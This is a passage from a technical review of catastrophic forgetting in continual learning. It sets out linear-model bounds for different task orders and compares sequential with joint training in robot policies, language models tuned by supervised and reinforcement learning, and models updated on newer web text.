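The speed depends on the angle $\theta$ between the lines, which is 45° here, because each projection multiplies the distance to the crossing point by $\cos\theta$. Suppose that both inputs have length 1 and the weights start on A's line, at distance 1 from the crossing point. After $k$ rounds the squared error on A is

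$$\cos^{4k-2}\theta \, \sin^2\theta .$$

| Rounds | Worst angle | Error on A at that angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 0.25 |
| 10 | 13° | 0.019 |
| 100 | 4° | 0.0018 |

Evron and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which tasks at intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after one round, but nearly identical tasks cause the most after many. In this example the worst error falls roughly as $0.18/k$, so no general guarantee for repeated tasks can shrink faster than $1/k$.

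A model can also perform almost as well as the joint solution when its weights are far from it. If the lines meet at 1°, ten rounds of training cover only 0.3% of the distance to the crossing point, yet the error on A is 0.0003 because the lines are so close together that a point on one nearly solves the other task. This is why Evron and colleagues could prove limits on forgetting that hold for any data, even though the weights can approach the joint solution arbitrarily slowly.

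### Order and repetition

If the order of the tasks is unrestricted, a linear model can forget almost everything. For example, suppose the solution lines of 100 tasks all cross at one point, with each line turned 0.9° from the one before. The weights start on the first line at distance 1 from the crossing point. Each projection moves them only slightly closer, so after all 100 tasks they are still 98.8% as far away as at the start, but they have rotated almost 90°. The squared error on task 1 is now 0.98, and the average over all tasks is 0.48, almost the same as before any training, even though joint training would solve every task.

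When the same 100 tasks are shuffled, neighbouring lines usually meet at a much wider angle, and each projection removes more than a quarter of the squared distance on average. The final error is below a billionth. Gradual change can therefore be the worst case for remembering old tasks, even though it does less harm to a network's ability to learn new ones.

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, proved that a random order is enough by itself, without any task coming back. Their proof starts from the fact that fully training on task $m$ equals one ordinary gradient step, with a learning rate of exactly 1, on the loss

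$$f_m(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{distance from } w \text{ to the nearest solution of task } m\big)^2 .$$

A random sequence of tasks is therefore a form of interleaved training that mixes whole tasks instead of individual examples. As the sequence grows, the weights settle at values that suit all the tasks, as they do when a network trains on shuffled images.

The table shows how fast the loss must fall, leaving out constants. $T$ is the number of different tasks, $k$ is the number of tasks trained on, counting repeats, $d$ is the number of weights, and $r$ is the average number of independent examples per task.

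| Order of tasks | Proven upper bounds | Slowest known case |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, no repeats | none that shrinks | does not shrink |
| Repeating cycle | $T^2/\sqrt{k}$, $T^2 d/k$, $T^3/k$ | $T^2/k$ |
| Random, with repeats | $d/k$, $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$, $1/k$ | $1/k$ |
| Random, no repeats | $(d-r)/T$, $1/\sqrt[4]{T}$ | $1/T$ |

Doubling the length of the sequence lowers the limit by only 16% at a rate of $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$, but halves it at $1/k$. In 2026, Dereziński and Dong reached $1/k$, the best possible rate, for random orders with repeats. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, then found a simpler proof that also covers other learning rates. They compare the full run with a run that skips a block of tasks. Because the tasks are random, the shortened run is statistically the same as the original run at an earlier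 moment. Training two copies of the model on the same tasks never pushes them further apart, so the shortened run stays close to the full one. The loss therefore can't vary much near the end, and the final loss can't be much worse than the average over the run, which was already known to fall as $1/k$.

Forgetting has also been bounded for linear classifiers. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) gives an upper bound of $2T^2/\sqrt{k}$ for repeating cycles and leaves open whether a similarly general bound exists for random orders. The 2025 paper by Evron and colleagues proves a bound for random orders that falls as $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$. The 2023 paper also reports that penalties like EWC's can prevent forgetting in linear regression but not in linear classification, which is consistent with the early failure of these penalties on the shapes.

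In these models some setting of the weights solves all the tasks perfectly, so the joint solution has zero loss. The loss on each task is also zero just after the model learns it. Averaged over the tasks seen so far, retention forgetting therefore equals the absolute gap to joint training, and any bound on one applies to the other. The relative gap is undefined because it would divide by zero. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) doesn't assume full training on each task, and needs separate bounds for the two quantities. For tasks in a repeating cycle, it bounds the loss on all the tasks together and the forgetting within a cycle.

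### Why accuracy still falls in practice

These theorems seem to contradict the experiments, in which longer sequences of new classes gave larger drops even though the order was random. One reason is that the limits are loose. The model's average loss cannot exceed 0.5 in the units of the 2025 paper, whatever the order of the tasks. The limit for random orders without repeats is $7/\sqrt[4]{k-1}$, which is below 0.5 only after more than 38,000 tasks. The alternative limit falls below 0.5 only after about twice as many tasks as the model has weights. Neither limit therefore restricts the loss on a sequence of 600 characters.

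All the limits are multiples of the squared size of the joint solution's weights. When each new task adds a class, the joint solution needs weights for another output, so its squared size could easily grow in proportion to the number of classes. That growth would cancel the $1/k$ factor in the limit, and the theory would no longer predict any improvement with length.

The theorems also require tasks that don't conflict. In the one-weight example with conflicting tasks, training fully on each task in turn keeps moving the weight between 1 and 0, so the mean loss never falls.

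Another difficulty is that an average over more and more tasks can improve while the early tasks get worse. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derived a formula for the final error of a linear network on any number of tasks. Suppose that all the tasks share the same hidden rule and that the inputs of any two tasks have a correlation of $m$. Their formula then simplifies, and the error on task $j$ after $P$ tasks is

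$$\big((1-m)^j - (1-m)^P\big)^2 .$$

An error of 1 is what a network gets by always answering zero, and joint training would reach 0. With $m = 0.3$, the errors are:

| Tasks learned | Error on task 1 | Average error over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The average error peaks at about seven tasks and then falls in proportion to $1/P$, as expected from the theorems. But the error on the first task keeps rising towards 0.49. The average improves only because later tasks, which the network still does well on, make up a growing share of the sequence. A relative drop based on average accuracy can likewise shrink while the network forgets early tasks, so long sequences need a plot of each task's final accuracy against its position in the sequence.

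Li and Hiratani also used their formula to find good task orders. They found that neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar, which agrees with the example of the slowly turning lines, and that the least typical tasks should come first. Both rules improved results on three image datasets.

*Formalizing Forgetting* reports an apparently opposite result. Final accuracy on the scrambled digits was 75.4% when two similar tasks were next to each other in a sequence of six, and 73.6% when they were five places apart. The amount of training probably explains the discrepancy. Li and Hiratani's theory assumes that the network trains fully on each task, while the digit experiment made a single pass through 2,000 images. The theory in *Formalizing Forgetting* favours spreading similar tasks out when each task has enough data and the loss is strongly curved, and grouping them otherwise.

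### Limits on retention forgetting alone

Two papers from 2026 avoid the assumption that one set of weights solves every task, but they bound only the loss of earlier performance, not the gap to a joint solution.

*Formalizing Forgetting* measures forgetting by how much further the weights end up from the best weights for each old task. For strongly curved losses, its limit depends on the factor

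$$q = 4\,(1-\gamma\mu)^n ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss and $n$ is the number of examples per task. If $q$ is below 1, the influence of each earlier change of task fades geometrically, and the limit stays bounded however long the sequence gets. If $q$ is above 1, the limit grows exponentially with the number of tasks. With $\gamma\mu = 0.01$, the dividing line is 138 examples per task. Real forgetting need not explode below that line, because the factor of 4 comes from the method of proof and not from the training.

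*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) bounds the expected rise in the loss on new examples from old tasks. For convex losses and a constant learning rate $c$, the limit is

$$F_T \le -\bar G + \frac{\beta c^2 L^2 N T}{4} + \frac{4 c L^2 N}{n},$$

where $N$ is the number of updates per task, $n$ is the number of training examples per task, and $L$ and $\beta$ limit how steep and how curved the loss can be. $\bar G$ measures how well the gradients of later tasks agree with those of earlier ones. If they agree, later training helps the old tasks and the limit falls. The middle term grows in proportion to the number of tasks, $T$.

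If the learning rate instead falls continuously over the whole sequence, as $c$ divided by the number of updates so far, the term that grew with length shrinks towards zero. But the total learning rate over task $j$ is then only about $c \ln\frac{j}{j-1}$, which is $0.69c$ for task 2, $0.11c$ for task 10 and $0.0017c$ for task 600. The network forgets little because later tasks barely change it, and its gap to joint training could be very large.

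A model can also forget a lot when the drop is zero. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) analyses a simplified language model that reads examples of several regression tasks in one prompt, without changing its weights. By the paper's formula, the model's prediction depends on a plain average over all the examples so far. If the tasks have unrelated rules of the same size, the squared error in the rule it applies to the first task is 0 after one task, 0.5 after two and 0.9 after ten. Shuffling the examples in the prompt would change neither the average nor the final error. The drop from interleaved to sequential order is therefore zero at every length, and all of the forgetting comes from conflict between the tasks.

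## How large is the drop in language models and robots?

Unlike most of the networks in the earlier experiments, a large pretrained model can often do part of a task before training on it. In recent comparisons of sequential and mixed training in such models, the drop varies widely, and the type of training explains much of the variation. Robot policies (networks that control a robot) trained by reinforcement learning end at most 7% behind their oracles. Language models that learn from worked examples end about 9% to 24% behind. Language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes beat the mixed reference and sometimes fall far behind it, depending on the order of the tasks.

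### Robot policies that start from a large model

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The models were pretrained on large collections of robot data, then trained in simulation on one handling task after another, with a reward only for success and no method to prevent forgetting. The oracle was trained on all the tasks jointly.

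Two features of the training matter later. The learning algorithm was GRPO, in which a model attempts the same task several times and shifts towards the attempts that did better than the group's average. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, so the correction can change the layer in only a few independent directions, 32 by default.

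The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Setting | Before training | Sequential | Oracle | Relative drop | Share of the oracle's gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks | 56.9% | 81.2% | 85.8% | 5.4% | 16% |
| Object tasks | 55.6% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 2.6% | 6% |
| Long tasks | 83.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Spatial, lighting differs by task | 55.7% | 82.4% | 87.0% | 5.3% | 15% |
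| Spatial, camera differs by task | 56.6% | 75.5% | 75.2% | −0.4% | −2% |
| Kitchen tasks, another model (Pi-0) | 18.9% | 29.5% | 31.4% | 6.1% | 15% |

The 1.9-point gap on the kitchen tasks is smaller than the standard error of either score. Hu and colleagues report a gap below 5% in all their variations. But when they reordered the spatial tasks in three ways, two of the sequences ended 5.6 and 6.0 points behind the oracle, relative drops of 6.5% and 7.0%.

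The ordinary relative drop flatters a pretrained model, because the denominator includes everything the model could do before the experiment began. Subtracting the starting accuracy $A_0$, in the same way as one subtracts chance, removes this:

$$D_0 = \frac{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{seq}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_0}.$$

On the spatial tasks, $D_0$ is 4.6/28.9, or 16%. The robot is 5% less successful than the oracle, and it gained 16% less than it would have from joint training. $D_0$ can exceed 100% if sequential training destroys some of the original ability.

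### Why the robots' gap closes

On the spatial tasks, average success on a task fell 0.3 points between when it was learned and the end of the sequence. The gap to the oracle was 4.6 points, so nearly all of that gap comes from learning the tasks less well to begin with.

Hu and colleagues tested this by doubling the practice on the weakest task in each of the three settings with the largest gaps. The sequential models then matched their oracles. If later tasks had been overwriting the weak one, more practice on it would probably have helped little, because the later tasks would still have followed it. The sequential models had stopped training on the weak task before learning all they could. Hu and colleagues suggest that joint practice needs fewer attempts because the tasks help each other.

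However, the sequential model needed the extra attempts, since the gap remains at equal practice. The 5% is therefore best read as a sign that sequential training takes longer. This matters more on a physical robot, where attempts are much harder to collect than in simulation.

On held-out spatial tasks, which neither model had trained on, the sequential model reached 57.1%, compared with 51.2% for the oracle and 51.5% before training. The relative drop on those tasks would be −12%. On held-out object tasks, the oracle did better, reaching 27.6% compared with 25.4% for the sequential model.

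The small drop depends on the whole recipe. The researchers removed one ingredient at a time on the spatial tasks:

| Version | Final success | Retention forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2% | 0.3 points |
| Supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 points |
| All weights trainable, no LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 points |
| Small network (12 million weights) | 13.1% | 11.4 points |

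The paper gives no separate oracle for these versions, so they have no relative drop of their own. The small network's forgetting score is also misleading. Its success rate fell from about 67% to 13%, but retention forgetting counts only losses after the network has learned a task. The network lost its original skill on later tasks before training on them, and then failed to relearn them.

LoRA doesn't seem to reduce forgetting only by limiting weight changes to a few directions. With 512 directions instead of 32, forgetting was still just 0.6 points, although the average layer changed in about as many directions as it did with all weights trainable. Without LoRA, the changes were far more uneven from layer to layer. Hu and colleagues think a few heavily altered layers cause the forgetting, though they did not test that by restoring those layers.

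### Parking from scratch

Small control networks trained from scratch still forget badly. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues trained simulated cars to park in perpendicular spaces, then in diagonal ones at 25° and 50°, then parallel to the road, with 500,000 steps per task. For the interleaved reference, they picked a random task for each attempt and trained for 2 million steps, so each task got the same amount of practice on average.

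The interleaved agents did about as well on each task as agents trained on that task alone. One network could therefore hold all four skills, as McCloskey and Cohen's network could hold all the sums. An agent trained on the tasks in sequence with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from its latest attempts, had a backward transfer of −0.904.

The paper shows the success rates as curves, but the backward transfer allows a rough estimate of the relative drop. If backward transfer is measured in success rates between 0 and 1, the agent must have learned the first three tasks to between 90% and 100% success and ended below 10% on them. PPO levelled off at about 60% on parallel parking, even with twice the practice. If the sequential and interleaved agents both reach 60% there, and the interleaved agent matches the sequential agent's peak on the other tasks, the relative drop is between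 75% and 82%.

GRPO also learns only from the latest attempts, so this feature alone can't have protected Hu and colleagues' robots. The failure of their 12-million-weight network also suggests that the feature isn't enough.

A second agent, SAC, learns from a store of its last million steps. It kept its skill at perpendicular parking until around step 1.25 million, by which time the store had started to discard steps from that task. SAC was in effect doing interleaved training until the discarding began. Adding EWC's penalty to PPO improved backward transfer only to −0.764 at best.

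### Language models that learn from worked examples

In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six language models on 15 kinds of text task, such as judging the sentiment of a passage. They trained either on all the tasks mixed together or on one task after another, in five different orders. They scored answers with ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The table shows plain LoRA's scores and the relative drops for plain LoRA and BADIT, the paper's own method, which keeps the updates of separate LoRA groups at right angles to each other.

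| Model | Mixed | Sequential | Drop, LoRA | Drop, BADIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 47.1 | 13% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.3 | 48.5 | 9% | 8% |
| Llama3-8B | 52.6 | 44.9 | 15% | 11% |
| Llama3-3B | 50.1 | 45.1 | 10% | 6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 55.2 | 46.8 | 15% | 16% |
| Gemma2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 17% | 13% |

In the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model dropped more, but sequential scores vary by 2 to 4 points between runs, so the differences may be noise. For Gemma2-9B, BADIT raised the sequential score from 46.8 to 48.3, but its drop was also larger because it raised the mixed score even more. Measuring each method against its own oracle again makes BADIT look worse, although it scores higher in both sequential and mixed training.

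Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared training on worked examples with reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and programming, either mixed or in stages, and used LoRA throughout.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% | 41.0% |
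| Worked examples, mixed | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% | 43.4% |
| Worked examples, in stages | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 33.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed | 85.2% | 43.2% | 37.0% | 15.7% | 45.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, in stages | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% | 49.1% |

The relative drop is 24% for worked examples and −8% for reinforcement learning. The paper reports a 23.1% decline for worked examples, but that figure averages the per-domain declines from the starting model, so its closeness to 24% is a coincidence. Most of the drop from mixed to staged training is in logic. Without that domain, the drop is 11%, which is in the range that Wang and colleagues found.

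Zhu and colleagues explain the contrast by how the two methods calculate their updates. For each question, GRPO has the model write $G$ answers. Each answer $k$ gets an advantage $A_k$, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. Write $S_k$ for the direction in weight space that makes answer $k$ more likely, and $\bar S$ for the average of these directions. The advantages sum to zero, so

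$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k \,(S_k - \bar S).$$

Whatever all the answers have in common cancels, so the update depends only on how the good answers differ from the bad ones. In supervised tuning nothing cancels, so the full update moves the weights towards an answer the model didn't write.

Their measurements fit this account. Supervised tuning changed the weights by about 7.4 in total length, and reinforcement learning by about 0.03. Reinforcement learning also changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions for different tasks, while the changes from supervised tuning overlapped heavily. The model trained with reinforcement learning ended with higher scores in all four domains, so its smaller weight changes do not mean that it learned less.

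Eliminating forgetting can only bring the drop to zero, so the −8% needs a different explanation. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others and dominate the updates in mixed training. If so, the mixed model was undertrained on some domains and is a weak reference.

### When reinforcement learning does forget

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained two models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and open-ended chat. The sequential runs made two passes through each domain, in either order. The mixed run made two passes through the combined data, for the same total number of steps.

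One of their three chat tests is scored from −100 to 100, so an average chat score can be zero or negative. A relative drop makes sense only if a score of zero means none of the ability is left. The last column therefore shows the drop with that test rescaled to 0 to 100.

| Model and order | Maths | Chat | Relative drop | Drop, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | – | – |
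| Qwen, maths then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | −1% | −3% |
| Qwen, chat then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | −5% | −6% |
| Llama, mixed | 34.1 | 23.4 | – | – |
| Llama, maths then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | −10% | −5% |
| Llama, chat then maths | 36.0 | −0.1 | 38% | 18% |

Rescaling one test halves the drop in the last row, but either way Llama lost much of its chat ability when trained in that order. Llama trained in the other order did better than the model trained on mixed data.

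Qwen's chat scores show both parts of the gap. A Qwen model trained only on chat scored 47.9. Training it on maths afterwards lowered this to 41.0, a retention forgetting of 6.9 points. When maths came first, the model scored only 38.3 immediately after chat training, a learning shortfall of 9.6 points. Cai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to maths training making the model's answers more uniform, because reinforcement learning needs varied answers to find better ones.

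The mixed model scored 38.0 on chat, 21% below the chat-only model, so Qwen's negative drops are measured against a reference with serious problems. The gradients from maths and chat often conflicted during mixed training.

Adding instruction following as a third domain made the order matter more. Averaged over the three domains, Qwen scored 47.3 after mixed training. It scored 43.5 after training on chat, then maths, then instructions, a drop of 8%. After maths, then chat, then instructions, it scored 15.8, a drop of 67%, and its maths score fell to 0.9. A score that close to zero may mean that the model's answers were in a form the grader rejected, as in the spurious forgetting described earlier. Cai and colleagues also found that maths scores collapsed during chat training unless the maths stage had strictly rewarded a fixed answer format.

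The drop also depends on how the oracle is trained. *CGL* (2026) teaches models to operate apps through their screens, one group of tasks at a time. Joint reinforcement learning reached 82.41% and joint supervised training reached 83.48%. A sequential method that matched the reinforcement learning oracle would show no drop from that oracle but a 1.3% drop from the supervised one. In one task order, *CGL*'s method slightly beat the reinforcement learning oracle but not the supervised oracle.

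### Updating a model on newer text

Most language models learn from web pages collected up to some date, so their knowledge becomes outdated. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated them month by month on another 110 or 330 billion tokens in total.

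The researchers trained seven oracle models from scratch, roughly one for every two years of data, each on equal amounts of text from every month up to its cutoff. The last, with a July 2024 cutoff, trained on 220 billion tokens, the same number as the sequential run, which used less compute than the seven oracles combined.

They scored the models by the logarithm of perplexity on held-out pages, minus the July 2024 oracle's score. A value of 0.08 means about 8% higher perplexity, and negative values are better than the oracle. These are the results for the 3-billion-weight models, with accuracy on a set of general language tests in the last column:

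| Training | Total tokens | Pages from earlier months | Pages from the current month | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 49.6% |
| Half new, half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 50.1% |
| Half replay, learning rate falling over the years | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 49.3% |
| Seven oracles | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 50.6% |

Training only on new data caused clear forgetting of older pages, and replay removed nearly all of it. The two perplexity columns average over all the monthly models, so they are closer to an average over the run than to a final drop. The general tests score only the last model, so they give a final relative drop, which is 2% without replay and 1% with half replay. These runs used twice as many tokens as the final oracle.

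The drops are small partly because the later data added little. The model trained on May 2013 alone already scored 48.5%, only 2.1 points below the oracle, and the run without replay finished 1.0 point below the oracle. When the researchers trained the 2013 model on the other 113 months shuffled together, it scored 49.9%. A good part of the 1.0-point gap may therefore come from starting with the 2013 model rather than from the monthly order, but repeated runs differ by about 0.3 points, which is too much to split the gap precisely.

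On fast-changing subjects, the sequential models beat the oracles. For the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, the run without replay scored −0.020 on earlier versions, better than the oracle series at 0.035. For mathematics questions, the oracle series did better, at −0.025 against 0.048. An oracle that weights every month equally does much of its training on pages from before PyTorch existed. It is a sensible reference if all years matter equally, but a poor one if the goal is to know how today's software works.

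### What an oracle costs at this scale

The seven oracles together used 2.6 times as many tokens as the 440-billion-token sequential run and 5.3 times as many as the 220-billion one. An oracle for each of the 114 months would take about

$$\sum_{t=0}^{113}\left(110 + 110\,\frac{t}{113}\right) = 18{,}810 \text{ billion tokens},$$

which is 85 times the cost of the smaller run. Even a single final oracle costs as much as the whole sequential history. For a developer whose model took months to train, measuring the relative drop once would mean training the model again, and avoiding that expense was the reason for updating it.

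Apart from the cost, researchers who tune a published model often can't shuffle the new data with the old because they don't have the model's original training data. Li and colleagues note that old data can also expire, and the developer then has to delete it.

In practice, researchers use cheaper references, and each one loses something.

Single-task models need no pooled data, and comparing against them shows whether the mixed model was weak, as with Qwen's chat scores. But the gap between them and the sequential model includes any conflict between the tasks and leaves out any benefit a joint model would get from training on the tasks together. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the mixed Qwen3-8B model scored 1.7 points below its single-task counterparts, so the sequential drop measured against those counterparts is about 16% instead of 13%. Training one model per task also takes a lot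 of compute when there are hundreds of tasks.

Smaller models make the full comparison practical. *CurLL* (2025) trains a language model with 135 million weights from scratch on stages of increasingly advanced skills, separately, jointly and in sequence. The results may not carry over to larger models. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 1-billion-weight model forgot slightly more than the 3-billion one without replay (0.079 against 0.072 at equal tokens), and the ranking of methods was similar. In the robot experiments, the gap was small with 7 billion weights, but performance collapsed with 12 million.

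A third option for the oracle is replay, which mixes new data with a sample of old data, using the same training budget as the method being tested. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes such a mix as an approximation of training on everything that takes fewer resources. *Forget About It* (Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main baseline for a method that repeatedly averages a model's weights with those of an earlier version. Over four text-classification tasks, at the same total number of tokens, averaging scored 78.4% and 10% replay scored 78.8%. With replay as the oracle, the relative drop would be 0.5%. But models trained with replay also forget, so these scores don't show how far either method is from joint training. With a larger model, averaging beat replay by 1.3 points, which would make the drop negative.

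Joint and sequential runs can differ in the amount of training as well as its order. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) trains a robot model for 24,000 steps on a joint mix of five tasks. The sequential run with replay also gets 24,000 steps, with 4,000 on the first task and 5,000 on each of the other four. The sequential run without replay gets 4,000 steps per task, or 20,000 in total, so its gap from the joint model includes the effect of training for 4,000 fewer steps. The joint run samples the tasks equally, because the software's default would have given larger datasets more of the training.

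### Comparing a model with its own past

The easiest reference to obtain is the model before the latest round of training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant or a specialist. The paper compares nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after a stage, on 12 public benchmarks.

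They scored individual questions because gains and losses would cancel in average accuracy, and knowing one president's name doesn't make up for forgetting another's. Forgetting is the share of questions that a model got right before the stage and wrong after it. Backward transfer is the share that it got wrong before the stage and right after it.

Guessing also causes such flips. With $k$ answer options, and accuracies of $a_{\text{pre}}$ before and $a_{\text{post}}$ after the stage, the share of questions that a model guesses right beforehand and then gets wrong is about

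$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}}),$$

and they subtract this from the forgetting they observe. Suppose that accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answers come right. The observed forgetting is 10%, the formula puts chance at 2%, and 8% remains. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its formula.)

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10% and moderate from 10% to 20%. Turning a general model into a coding or maths specialist caused low to moderate forgetting. Instruction tuning did too, with higher losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less in both kinds of training. Training a base model to reason step by step usually caused little forgetting and brought large gains in maths and logic. These losses are milder than much of the research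 on continual learning suggests.

Without an interleaved reference, however, we can't separate the losses caused by training order from those any assistant would have had. Some flips may also have nothing to do with training. The models chose their answers partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The paper therefore recommends averaging over several seeds. Some losses were also failures in how the model expressed its answer. For example, one coding model answered a question about US presidents and then continued with program code.

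### Safety as one stage of a sequence

The relative drop can also be used to compare training a model for safety in a separate stage with mixing safety data into the rest of its training. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on logic, maths, code, safety and instruction following. In each domain, the model wrote text and learned to imitate an expert model's output probabilities on that text. The oracle learned from all five experts at once.

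Averaged over 14 tests, sequential training ended 6.2 points below the oracle, which needs every expert to be available at the same time. Qiu points out that the earlier experts may be gone by the time a new domain arrives. Using the model from the previous stage as the teacher for all earlier domains recovered 5.8 of the 6.2 points, with seven practice steps per earlier domain at each stage. Keeping a copy of the model from every stage and learning from all of them at the end recovered 5.9. The extra practice in the first method grows from 70 steps for five domains to 1,330 for twenty.

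The 6.2 points are an average over all five domains, and such an average can hide a safety failure. Qiu also merged the experts' weights without further training, using TIES, a method that resolves conflicts between their weight changes. Merging the experts one stage at a time gave a higher average than any of the trained models, including the oracle. But the merged model responded safely to only 19.6% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a test made up of harmful requests.
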